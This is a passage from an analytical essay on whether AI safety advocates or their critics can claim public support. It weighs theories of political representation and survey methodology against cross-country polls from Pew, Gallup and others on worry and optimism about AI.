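Many advocates reject the premise about a trade-off, replying that present and future dangers don't compete for people's concern. This reply has good experimental support. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how serious those would be.

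The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

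The experiments also lend some support to the critics. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading the frightening headlines. The result also concerns only what individuals feel after reading a few headlines, while Orembo's complaint is about the choice a safety institute with a fixed budget still has to make between testing a model for bioweapons knowledge and testing it in Hausa.

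Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people are feeling the effects of AI on their lives now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. McCoy is right that people can rank a risk low and still believe in it. But they do still rank it low, so McCoy's point can defend the claim that the public shares the advocates' worry, but not the claim that it shares their priorities.

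### Researchers outside the West

Advocates can also point to African and Asian researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued that countries such as India could help prevent an AI catastrophe, because they may host important data centres and supply the workers whose feedback trains models. In the 2024 paper, Abungu and a different group of co-authors listed six dangers for the Global South, from economic decline to mass death. They said human extinction would conflict with the care for future generations in many of the region's traditions, though the example they cited is a 1955 work on southern Africa. On the Brookings panel, Jam Kraprayoon argued that advanced AI could strengthen the criminal networks that run scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, which would be both a model risk and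 a local one.

This reply shows that Westerners are not the only people with reason to care about the most powerful models. It does not answer either argument's premises about public opinion, because a few dozen researchers do not represent the public, and neither do the eight Africans whom Adoyi (2026), in *Could AI threaten humanity?*, asked whether AI might eventually kill everyone. A sceptic could also discount some of the researchers for belonging to the same network as Western advocates. Abungu, for example, is affiliated with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But discounting people for their ties to Western institutions would exclude critics too, since Arora teaches in the Netherlands and Brookings is in Washington.

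African governments, at least, seem closer to what Arora describes. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that those it examines tend to "lead with opportunity and relegate risk". It argues that the trade-off between innovation and safety is largely artificial, and urges these governments to join global safety forums before others set the rules.

Several researchers have tried to combine the two agendas. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) covers both immediate harms and remote, potentially catastrophic ones, and proposes an African safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Okolo and Abungu even co-wrote Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* with Joanna Wiaterek. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young campaigners in several countries,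 calls for safety institutes, protection of human rights and a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. It warns that countries may dismiss agreements made without the Global South as "Western-centric or neo-colonial".

These proposals weaken the claim that the agendas are rivals, but they leave out the advocates' best-known demands. Neither the five-point plan from Segun and colleagues nor the recommendations in Abungu's 2024 paper include a pause on advanced AI or a ban on superintelligence. The first point of the five-point plan is to protect the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects.

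Advocates could become more representative by moving in that direction, but Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement that took up everyone's grievances might end up dropping extinction risk. Leicht would rather rely on the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. That could be the better way to pass a law against a danger most voters rarely think about, but advocates who choose it would be asking legislators to trust the experts, and would have much less reason to claim that they represent the public.

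## The case that polls cannot settle who speaks for the public

Advocates who cite majorities and critics who cite optimism in the Global South both assume that a good enough survey would show who speaks for the public. Political scientists and sociologists have raised two doubts. First, a group may need some kind of permission from people to speak for them, and answering a questionnaire doesn't give it. Second, some of the opinions in a survey may not have existed until the pollster asked. Both doubts predate the debate about AI and apply to campaigners on any subject.

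### Claims to represent people

After an election it is easy to say who represents whom, because the winner represents the district. Saward (2006) wanted an account of representation that would also cover campaigners, celebrities and others whom nobody elected. *The Representative Claim* treats representation as a claim that someone makes and other people can accept or reject. A maker presents a subject, the would-be representative, to an audience as standing for an object. For example, anti-globalisation protesters who marched in Genoa presented themselves and their movements to Western governments as representatives of the oppressed.

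Saward distinguishes the object, which is a picture of the people being represented, from the referent, which is the people themselves, much as a Rembrandt self-portrait differs from Rembrandt. Whoever makes the picture has to leave something out, and the people it depicts can always dispute it.

In the press release by Hardin for the 2025 statement on superintelligence, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complained that AI developers had never asked humanity for its consent, then said, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

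| Part of the claim | Meaning | In Aguirre's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever makes the claim | Anthony Aguirre |
| Subject | The would-be representative | The Future of Life Institute ("we") |
| Object | A picture of the people it speaks for | A humanity that has considered the race to superintelligence and rejected it |
| Referent | The people themselves | Everyone alive, of whom 2,000 American adults took the survey |
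| Audience | Whoever the maker hopes to convince | Journalists, governments and the public |

People's views vary much more than this picture suggests. "They" leaves out people in every other country and the more than one in three Americans surveyed who did not take that view.

Aguirre could reply that the sentence reported a poll and that the institute never claimed to represent anyone. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes two meanings of "represent": acting for someone, as a lawyer does, and portraying someone as something, as a painter does. Aguirre's sentence is mainly a portrayal, so a survey can help check whether it is accurate. But the same press release uses the portrayal to support a demand for a prohibition, and a group that makes demands in humanity's name is at least close to acting for it. Whether a group may act for people depends on its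 relationship with them.

### Agreement and authorisation

Montanaro examines that relationship in *Who Elected Oxfam?* The title comes from a 2000 *Economist* article that complained that protest groups and charities were powerful, unelected and often unrepresentative. Montanaro takes the question seriously but doesn't accept that representatives must be elected. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, represented Black Americans who faced racial injustice, although no electorate had chosen him.

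Montanaro calls such people self-appointed representatives. She mainly asks whether the people they speak for authorise them to speak, and whether those people can hold them accountable by demanding explanations and withdrawing approval. To answer, she separates the claimed constituency, the people a representative speaks for, from the authorising constituency, the people who can approve or discipline the representative. The musician Bono, for example, claims to speak for Africans affected by poverty and disease, but seeks authorisation from the more than 7 million members of his organisation, ONE. If few members are among the people he claims to speak for, the arrangement may be paternalistic. It could still help those Africans a lot, but Montanaro would not call it recognisably democratic.

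As Aguirre words it, the Future of Life Institute's claimed constituency is humanity. Its authorising constituency is far smaller, and probably consists of its board, donors and perhaps some supporters. The people who signed the statement endorsed its text but did not give the institute permission to negotiate for them. The survey's respondents did even less, since they only answered some questions once and would have no way to object if the institute changed its position next year.

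This matters when the institute has to negotiate. Suppose a legislator offers to require safety tests if the institute drops its demand for a prohibition. Among the 64% in its poll who objected to superhuman AI, many of those who would accept it once it was safe might take the deal, while those who would never accept it would probably see a betrayal. The institute can't tell from the combined figure whether to agree, and a representative has to make many decisions that no pollster has asked about.

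The same survey suggests that people can agree with advocates and still not want a spokesperson. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five said nobody, as did 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact. The pollster found this distrust most common among people who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, the group whose views the institute cites. Others trusted AI researchers at non-profits, so some advocates may have a following, but the pollster didn't ask whether those researchers should speak for anyone.

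A good reply is that almost everyone in the debate fails the test of authorisation. No public authorised the executives who are building advanced AI, and nobody in the Global South elected the scholars who describe the region's hopes or worries. Governments do have authorisation, but as Montanaro points out, a vote is an imprecise signal of what a voter wants because it covers a party's whole platform. A Briton who voted Labour in 2024 may have wanted the AI legislation the party promised, or may never have heard of the promise.

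Surveys are also much better at refuting a claim about what people think than at giving anyone a mandate. Saward's own example shows this, though perhaps not as intended. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and Saward writes that the vote did not substantially bear this out. But people who worried about immigration may have voted Labour for other reasons. A survey could have tested Howard's portrayal directly by asking people how concerned they were.

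The same goes for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that even among Americans who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it. That is evidence against the claim that only pessimists want the government to do more. Likewise, if Aguirre's poll had found that most Americans wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, the sentence about humanity would have been very hard to defend.

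In an essay for openDemocracy, Saward advises sceptics to ask what people think of a claim to speak for them, and whether those people have a chance to make counter-claims. A survey is one of the few such chances for people who will never write to a campaign group, but it is a limited one because they can only answer what the pollster asks.

### Opinions made up on the spot

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse published evidence that many survey answers do not express an opinion. He used a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

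Even if only 30% of people held firm views and the other 70% picked one of two answers at random, 13 in 20 would give the same answer twice. All of the first group would repeat their answers, and so would half of the second by chance, which makes 30% plus 35%, or 65%.

People might instead have been changing their minds for good reasons. Converse tested this by comparing how well people's first and second answers predicted their third. If opinions drift gradually, the second answer should be the better predictor. On a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, the first answer predicted the third as well as the second did. The results were consistent with a public in which fewer than 20% had a stable opinion and everyone else was guessing. Other questions fitted this model less closely, and people who had brought up a subject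 unprompted gave much steadier answers about it.

Superintelligence is at least as remote from most people's lives as the ownership of power stations, but random answers can't explain the most lopsided polls on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 6% opposed an off switch for the most powerful systems. Half of the people answering at random would have opposed it, so they can't have made up more than 12% of the sample. Random answers pull a result towards an even split, so if anything they make a majority look smaller than it is.

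But people without a settled view may answer with whatever ideas come to mind first, rather than at random. Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer in this way. This would explain why rival polls on California's Senate Bill 1047 gave opposite results, since each question had just presented people with different arguments. For advocates this is a more serious problem than random answers, because a slanted question pushes the answers in one direction, and a larger sample will not remove the slant.

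The best reply to Converse blames the questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argue that any single question is a crude instrument, so answers to it will wobble even when the opinion behind them is steady. If each question has its own independent error, averaging several questions on the same subject lets the errors cancel out. Suppose that people's answers to one question have a correlation of *r* between two interviews. The average of *n* similar questions should then have a correlation of

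*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten questions give a correlation of about 0.81 even when *r* is only 0.3, a value that can make it look as if the public has barely any settled opinions. In real survey data, Ansolabehere and colleagues found that stability rose steadily as they added questions, and could approach that of party loyalty, one of the most durable political attitudes.

Averaging, however, recovers only a general leaning, not a view on a particular law. Someone may reliably want more caution about AI while having no fixed opinion on whether to ban superintelligence. A steady national total doesn't show that individual opinions are stable either, since people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. To find out whether opinion on AI is stable in Converse's sense, pollsters need to survey the same people again.

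Answers that stay consistent across wordings and over the years are unlikely to be random. In each of several differently worded polls, fewer than one in ten Americans said the pace of AI was too slow. People who were guessing would have chosen that answer far more often.

Surveys can also miss real opinions. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller reassessed his influential book on how political elites shape what people tell pollsters. He conceded that he had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster.

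### Whose question is it?

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a more radical objection. *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (Bourdieu, 1973) argues that even polls with good samples rest on three false assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

His evidence for the last point came from French polls on education. He and his colleagues found fewer than 20 questions from 1960 to 1963, and more than 200 after the student revolt of May 1968. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, a question that worried people in power, and rarely asked whether schools should teach differently. Bourdieu therefore wanted to know who could afford to pay for a poll. He also remarked that politicians now claim to have public opinion on their side, as they once claimed to have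 God.

The Future of Life Institute believes its 2025 poll was the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing superintelligence. If so, a group that wanted to restrict superintelligence paid for the first poll to ask Americans about it in detail.

Academic surveys have a similar problem. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. In 38 of them, researchers designed the survey without feedback from participants. Only six of the 44 papers had any authors from the Global South. This should worry people who cite Asian or African optimism about AI as much as it worries AI safety advocates.

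Bourdieu also considered people who give no answer. In an invented example, 20% of people favour the government, 50% oppose it and 30% don't reply. If a newspaper drops the last group, it reports 29% support and 71% opposition. In his data, women were less likely than men to answer political questions, and less educated people were less likely to answer questions that required knowledge. A result that leaves out people who don't answer can therefore overrepresent those who already feel entitled to an opinion.

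Pollsters can partly answer this objection by reporting how many people don't reply, and by asking unprompted questions to see whether people raise the issue on their own. With AI, they often haven't. But a question can deserve an answer even if few people would have raised it. A law on superintelligence would affect people who have never thought about the subject, and asking them seems better than leaving the matter to those who have.

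Bourdieu is right that some people's opinions carry more weight in politics than others'. He observed that an education minister responds to telephone calls from influential people and pays much less attention to the average opinion. This helps explain why a large majority in a poll can have so little effect on legislation. It doesn't show that the minister is right to ignore the majority, and counting everyone equally is a reasonable principle for a democracy even where some people have more influence than others.

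He also suggested that a survey would be more realistic if it told people where the groups they know stood, since people normally form opinions by choosing between such groups. The joint poll on Senate Bill 1047 came close to this by naming prominent supporters and opponents, and support for the bill still exceeded opposition, though by a smaller margin.

### Which claims a survey can test

Surveys are best at testing plain descriptions of what a specific public thinks. The Future of Life Institute's poll, for example, supports the claim that most American adults think nobody should build superhuman AI until it is safe, or ever. If Aguirre had said that instead of speaking about humanity, Saward and Montanaro would have little to object to.

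One poll is not enough to show that voters support a particular law. Pollsters would have to try several wordings, include the opponents' best arguments, and interview some of the same people again later. To show that the public puts AI risk first, they would have to ask a question that lets people name a different priority.

None of these methods can show the "clear mandate" that the institute claims its poll signals. A pollster could ask people whether they accept the institute as speaking for them, and a yes would be better evidence of consent than any majority for a pause. But people who said yes would still need some way to change their minds and be heard, such as a membership with a vote on the institute's demands.

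## How worried people are in different countries

In a typical country, about twice as many people are mainly worried about AI as are mainly excited about it, and those with mixed feelings outnumber either group. People in rich countries tend to worry more than people in poorer ones, and people in English-speaking countries more than those in most of continental Europe. Beyond that, results depend heavily on the question asked. In September 2026, Pew Research Center and Gallup each published results from 37 countries, less than a week apart, under headlines that suggested opposite conclusions.

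### Pew's surveys of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed country figures come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. It used phone interviews in 13 rich countries, face-to-face interviews in Israel and nine middle-income countries, and a randomly recruited panel in Australia. In June it surveyed 5,023 Americans.

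Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The cross-country medians were 34% mainly concerned, 42% both equally and 16% mainly excited. The United States and Italy had the largest shares who were mainly concerned, at 50% each, so no country had a clear majority who felt that way. Israel had the largest share who were mainly excited, at 29%.

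The figures for poorer countries are less reliable because more people gave no answer. In India, 19% were mainly concerned, 39% had mixed feelings and 16% were mainly excited, which leaves about 26% who gave no answer. In Nigeria and Turkey about 20% gave none, compared with 1% or 2% in most of the rich countries. So India's low figure for concern partly reflects people who didn't answer. Among Indians who did, 26% were mainly concerned and 22% mainly excited, so concern was much less common than in the United States, but excitement wasn't widespread either.

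Many people who did answer knew almost nothing about the subject. In Kenya, 49% of adults said they had heard or read nothing about AI, yet only about 9% gave no answer on how AI made them feel. So at least 40% of Kenyan adults must have described their feelings about something they had not heard of before the interview. In Indonesia the equivalent figure is at least 38%. Converse would have expected people in this position to make up an opinion on the spot.

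Pew expanded the survey to 37 countries in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported growing awareness of AI and "growing concern in some places". The medians were 37% more concerned than excited and 41% equally concerned and excited, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The rise from 34% to 37% doesn't establish a trend, because changing the list of countries can change the median even if nobody has changed their mind.

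In the United States, 52% of respondents told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they were mainly concerned about AI, up slightly from 50% a year before. The change was clearer in South Korea. In 2025, 22% of South Koreans were mainly excited and 16% were mainly concerned, and Israel was the only other country surveyed where the excited outnumbered the concerned. In 2026 Israel was the only one, as TechSpot noted, so South Koreans seem to have become more worried.

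People were more pessimistic about jobs than about AI in general. Across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected AI to leave their country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 9% expected more. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected gains than losses, by 27% to 26%. This is hard to reconcile with the optimism about jobs in the Global South that TechCabal reported. Pew's respondents could say that AI would make little difference or that they weren't sure, and a median of 25% were unsure. Some of the optimism in other polls may come from people who would have chosen one of those options.

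Pew published its results on 17 September 2026 and Gallup on 22 September. Interviewing people in dozens of countries takes months, so nearly all the answers must have been given before that month's burst of warnings about extinction. Worry may well be higher now, at least in countries where the warnings were big news.

### Why Gallup found more optimism

Gallup is asking about AI in its 2026 World Poll, which will eventually cover about 140 countries. Microsoft, which sells AI products, is its partner in the AI research. Optimism outweighed concern in the first 37 countries, as Diego-Rosell (2026) reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve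 their daily lives, and in 18 a majority expected it to be good for their country. The three countries where positive feelings were not more common were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

Gallup and Pew conflict less than they seem to, because Pew reported that concern had grown in some places, while Gallup's headline described how widespread optimism was at the time of its survey. Worry can grow in several countries and still be less common than positive feelings in all of them. Gallup could not have detected growing concern because it had never asked these questions worldwide before.

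But the two pollsters also seem to disagree about how worried people are. Pew found more people mainly excited than mainly concerned in only one of 37 countries, while Gallup found that positive feelings led in 34 countries. The lists of countries differ, since Gallup did not yet have results for Germany and France, but a few different countries can't explain a gap that large.

The answer options explain much of the difference between Pew's and Gallup's results. Pew asked people which of their feelings about AI was stronger, and let them answer that they felt both equally. Gallup asked separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but is somewhat more worried about losing their job would count as mainly concerned in Pew's survey, but could report both a positive and a negative feeling in Gallup's.

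Pew's and Gallup's questions can give different impressions of the same opinions. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 are mainly concerned about AI, and half of those also feel something positive about it. Another 50 have mixed feelings. All of them feel something positive, and 30 of them are also worried. Fifteen are mainly excited and not worried at all, and five have never heard of AI. Pew's question would show 30% mainly concerned and 15% mainly excited. Gallup asks only people who have heard of AI how they feel about it, so its questions would show 80 of the remaining 95 with a positive feeling and 60 with a negative one. A newspaper could accurately report either that concern is twice as common as excitement or that positive feelings are clearly more common than negative ones.

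Similar mixed feelings are common in other surveys. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth edition of its annual AI Monitor, found nearly equal excitement and nervousness across 32 countries, often in the same people. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of its AI Index, reports that 59% of respondents in 2025 said AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said these products made them nervous. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% must have agreed with both statements. The share who saw more benefits had risen from 55% in 2024, and the share who were nervous had also increased. A campaigner could therefore claim that global opinion of AI is improving or getting worse by quoting only one of these trends.

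Canada's results suggest that the answer options are not the whole explanation. In Pew's 2025 survey, 45% of Canadians were mainly concerned, 45% had mixed feelings and only 9% were mainly excited. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that Canada was near the top for worry, yet it wasn't one of the three countries where negative feelings led. If every Canadian with mixed feelings had reported one positive and one negative feeling, 90% of Canadians would have reported something negative. Positive feelings would have matched that only if four in five of the mainly concerned had also reported something positive, which is possible but seems high. More likely, many of the people with mixed feelings did not say they were worried when Gallup asked, perhaps because they were thinking of something different.

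### What people take "AI" to mean

Before the World Poll, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. Interviewers asked them how they understood each question and how they arrived at their answer. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that when participants explained what AI meant to them, they generally described chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South African participants called all AI "ChatGPT".

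Gallup also tested definitions of AI, and an abstract one about computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused participants more than it helped. The final version therefore lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

Pew's definition was closer to the one Gallup rejected. Pew Research Center (2025) told respondents that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, then asked how they felt about its "increased use" in daily life. Someone who has just heard the name of a chatbot may think of help with a letter, while someone asked about AI's increased use may think of cameras, automated call centres and software that rejects job applications. Gallup's wording suggests a product that people can choose to use, and Pew's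 suggests a trend that will affect them regardless, so people may well feel better about the product.

The interviews also led Gallup to drop a question much like Pew's, because participants objected to having to choose whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the fifteenth employee of his company, but he also worried that AI would take South Africans' jobs and said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Forty-eight interviews are too few to show how common such mixed feelings are, but a question that allows only one answer would miss them.

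Separate yes/no questions have their own weakness, because the result depends on which feelings the pollster lists. Few people are likely to say that a chatbot makes them sad, for example. If the list includes several negative feelings that hardly anyone has about software, the comparison will be skewed toward positive feelings.

The results also depend on who answered. A median of 81% of adults in Gallup's 37 countries were aware of AI, so in a typical country nearly a fifth did not answer the questions about feelings. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Leaving out people who have heard nothing therefore probably makes a country look more excited about AI than it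 is. The effect can't be large in rich countries, where nearly everyone has heard of AI.

The answer options, the description of AI and the exclusion of people unaware of AI can plausibly account for most of the conflict between the two surveys. The surveys agree much more on how countries rank than on how worried people are. Both put the United States among the most negative publics, and both found worry most widespread in rich Western countries. Advocates and critics can fairly safely compare countries within one survey, but whether "most people" in the world appear worried or hopeful often depends on the question format the pollster chose.

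### How far the format can move a result

The figures for a single country can change a lot depending on the question asked. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Google reported that 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. In a Pew survey that June, only 10% said they were mainly excited.

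The threefold difference in enthusiasm between the two polls, taken a summer apart, reflects the answer choices rather than a change in opinion. Pew offered a middle option, which 38% of Americans chose, and a question that pushes people to choose a side will count some of them as excited. The two results would match if 23 of those 38 points had moved to the excited side.

The same reasoning doesn't explain Mexico's results. Google reported that 69% of Mexicans were excited. In Pew's survey earlier that year, 13% were mainly excited and 47% were equally excited and concerned. Counting everyone in both groups as excited gives only 60%, and adding those who gave no answer raises it to about 65%. Something else must explain the rest of the gap. Google asked about "possibilities", which sounds more positive than Pew's "increased use", and its online survey missed people whom Pew's interviewers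 could find at home.

YouGov used a longer list of feelings in a survey of 17 markets about AI's role in everyday life over the next decade. Cautious was the most common, at 22%, followed by concerned at 17%, optimistic at 16% and excited at 7%. Indonesians were the most likely to call themselves cautious, at 34%. YouGov concluded that attitudes leaned towards caution, but without the cautious group, positive feelings would have led concern by 23% to 17%. Cautious people aren't necessarily against AI, and may only want to check what a chatbot tells them.

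### Rich and poor countries

In Pew's 2026 report, Lippert and colleagues describe concerns about AI as "especially widespread in high-income countries". In 2025, the difference was small. Poushter and colleagues found that the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% across 16 high-income countries and 31% across nine middle-income countries. Excluding people who gave no answer narrows the gap to about four points.

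The median share of people who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups, and the mainly excited did not outnumber the mainly concerned in any of the nine middle-income countries. They did so only in Israel and South Korea, which are both rich. This is a problem for critics such as Arora, whose argument depends on most people in the Global South feeling more hope than fear. In Pew's data, people in these middle-income countries are less worried than Americans but no more excited than Germans or the Dutch.

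The critics have stronger evidence when pollsters ask what people expect AI to do. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany, as GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. Nigeria had the most positive balance, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. In the KPMG survey, people in China were about twice as likely as Americans to see more benefit than risk. So the gap between richer and poorer countries looks large on expected benefit but small on excitement. A Nigerian can expect AI to help the country and still feel uneasy about it.

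People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to worry more about AI, even though Gallup also found that daily users generally trust it more and feel better about it than other people do. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 60% of adults in a rich country use AI daily, and 40% of those users and 70% of non-users are worried, which makes 52% of all adults. In a poorer country, suppose 20% use AI daily, and 15% of users and 35% of non-users are worried, which makes 31%. Users are less worried than non-users in both countries, but the rich country is more worried overall because its users and non-users are each more worried than those in the poorer country.

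That doesn't explain why the starting level is higher. It also means that the calm of daily users doesn't show that wider use would make a country less worried. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the biggest unanswered question was whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. Gallup also asked only whether people trusted AI to give accurate information, and someone can trust a chatbot's facts without believing that the technology or its makers are safe.

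### Where the West and the rest don't divide

Two of the three countries where negative feelings led in Gallup's results were Egypt and Palestine, so it is hard to accept Diego-Rosell's further claim that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". He suggested that people there may have been expressing broader stress, which is plausible for Palestinians living through a war. But Gault raised the same possibility for Americans, so it is no reason to discount only the Egyptian and Palestinian results.

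The results of another survey, of Generation Z only, follow the division less closely. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (May 2026) gives the share of young people in more than 30 countries and territories who called the dangers of AI "very serious". The table compares its results with the 2025 figures for all adults from Poushter and colleagues. The no-answer column is 100% minus the other three columns, so rounding may make it off by a point.

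| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | No answer | Gen Z: dangers "very serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 30% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 34% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 24% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 12% |
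| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 40% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% |

India ranks second from last for concern among adults but ties with the United States for the largest share of young people who see very serious dangers. Italy shows the opposite pattern. Age must explain some of this, since the last column excludes older Italians. The question also explains some of it, since people can think a danger is very serious and still look forward to the technology. Young Indonesians and South Africans (39% each) were also more than twice as likely to see very serious dangers as young people in France and Sweden (18% each) or the Netherlands (16%). An advocate could fairly cite these figures against the claim that only people in wealthy Western countries fear AI, though the question didn't specify which dangers.

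Japan and South Korea are the clearest exceptions to the pattern that people in rich countries worry about AI. Lack of awareness can't explain this in Japan, where 53% of adults had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in Pew's survey. Unusually many people in both countries gave the middle answer, and some of that may come from a habit of choosing moderate answers, which varies between cultures. But *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) also reports that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. Its data come from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in 29 countries asked the same questions.

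In South Korea, 76% of people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. South Koreans seem to expect serious disruption without being mainly concerned about AI in daily life, and a single score for worry can't show both.

Brazil can be cited as an example of either optimism in the global South or worldwide worry about AI, depending on the survey. It ranked fourth of 25 countries for concern in Pew's 2025 survey, just behind Australia, but fourth of 15 for optimism about AI's effect on society in Public First's poll. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, and 30% of them had heard nothing about AI. The questions also differed, as Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, while Public First asked about its consequences for society.

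Stanford HAI lists Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world about AI. Yet the Philippines had the highest concern on all three AI questions among the 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme. About 82% of Filipinos worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, compared with about 68% of Americans and 43% of Finns.

Western countries also differ from one another. YouGov surveyed nine of them and found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more likely to be negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Pew found a similar split in 2025. The share of people who were mainly concerned averaged 46% in those four English-speaking countries and 37% in the nine continental European countries Pew surveyed. There were exceptions, as the share in Italy (50%)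 matched that in the United States, and the share in Greece (47%) was higher than in Canada or the United Kingdom.

Language may partly explain why some countries are more worried than others. Diego-Rosell named six countries near the top for worry in Gallup's data, and English is widely spoken in all of them: the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Most of the leading AI companies are American, as are many of the people warning about them, so people who read English-language news probably see more of those warnings. But young Dutch people, who read plenty of English, were among the least alarmed in GlobeScan's survey. The explanation remains a guess. If it is right, it would support critics who say that worry spreads from the places where advocates are most vocal.

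### Differences inside countries

Worry about AI can vary more within a country than between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. This 41-point gap is wider than the one between the United States and South Korea, the most and least worried of the 25 countries. Greece is an extreme case, but older people were more worried than the young in 18 countries. Women were more worried than men in many countries, including the United Kingdom, where 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned.

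Bautista and colleagues used a statistical model that included only each person's country to estimate what share of the variation in answers was between countries. For worry about jobs, discomfort with driverless cars and discomfort with robotic surgery, the share was only about 5% to 7%, and the rest was between people in the same country. The interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026, so some of the differences between countries may be due to when people were interviewed.

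A share of 6% sounds negligible, but it is enough to change a majority. For a yes/no outcome, the usual formula for this share is

*V* / (*V* + π²/3),

where *V* is the variance between countries on the scale of log odds. A share of 6% gives a *V* of about 0.21, or a standard deviation of 0.46. If 60% of people are worried in an average country, about two thirds of countries should then fall between 49% and 70%. Knowing where someone lives is therefore a poor guide to whether they worry about AI. A government still has to answer to its whole electorate, and one with 70% worried has more reason to act on AI than one with 49%.

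## Whether optimism in Africa, Asia and Latin America depends on who is surveyed

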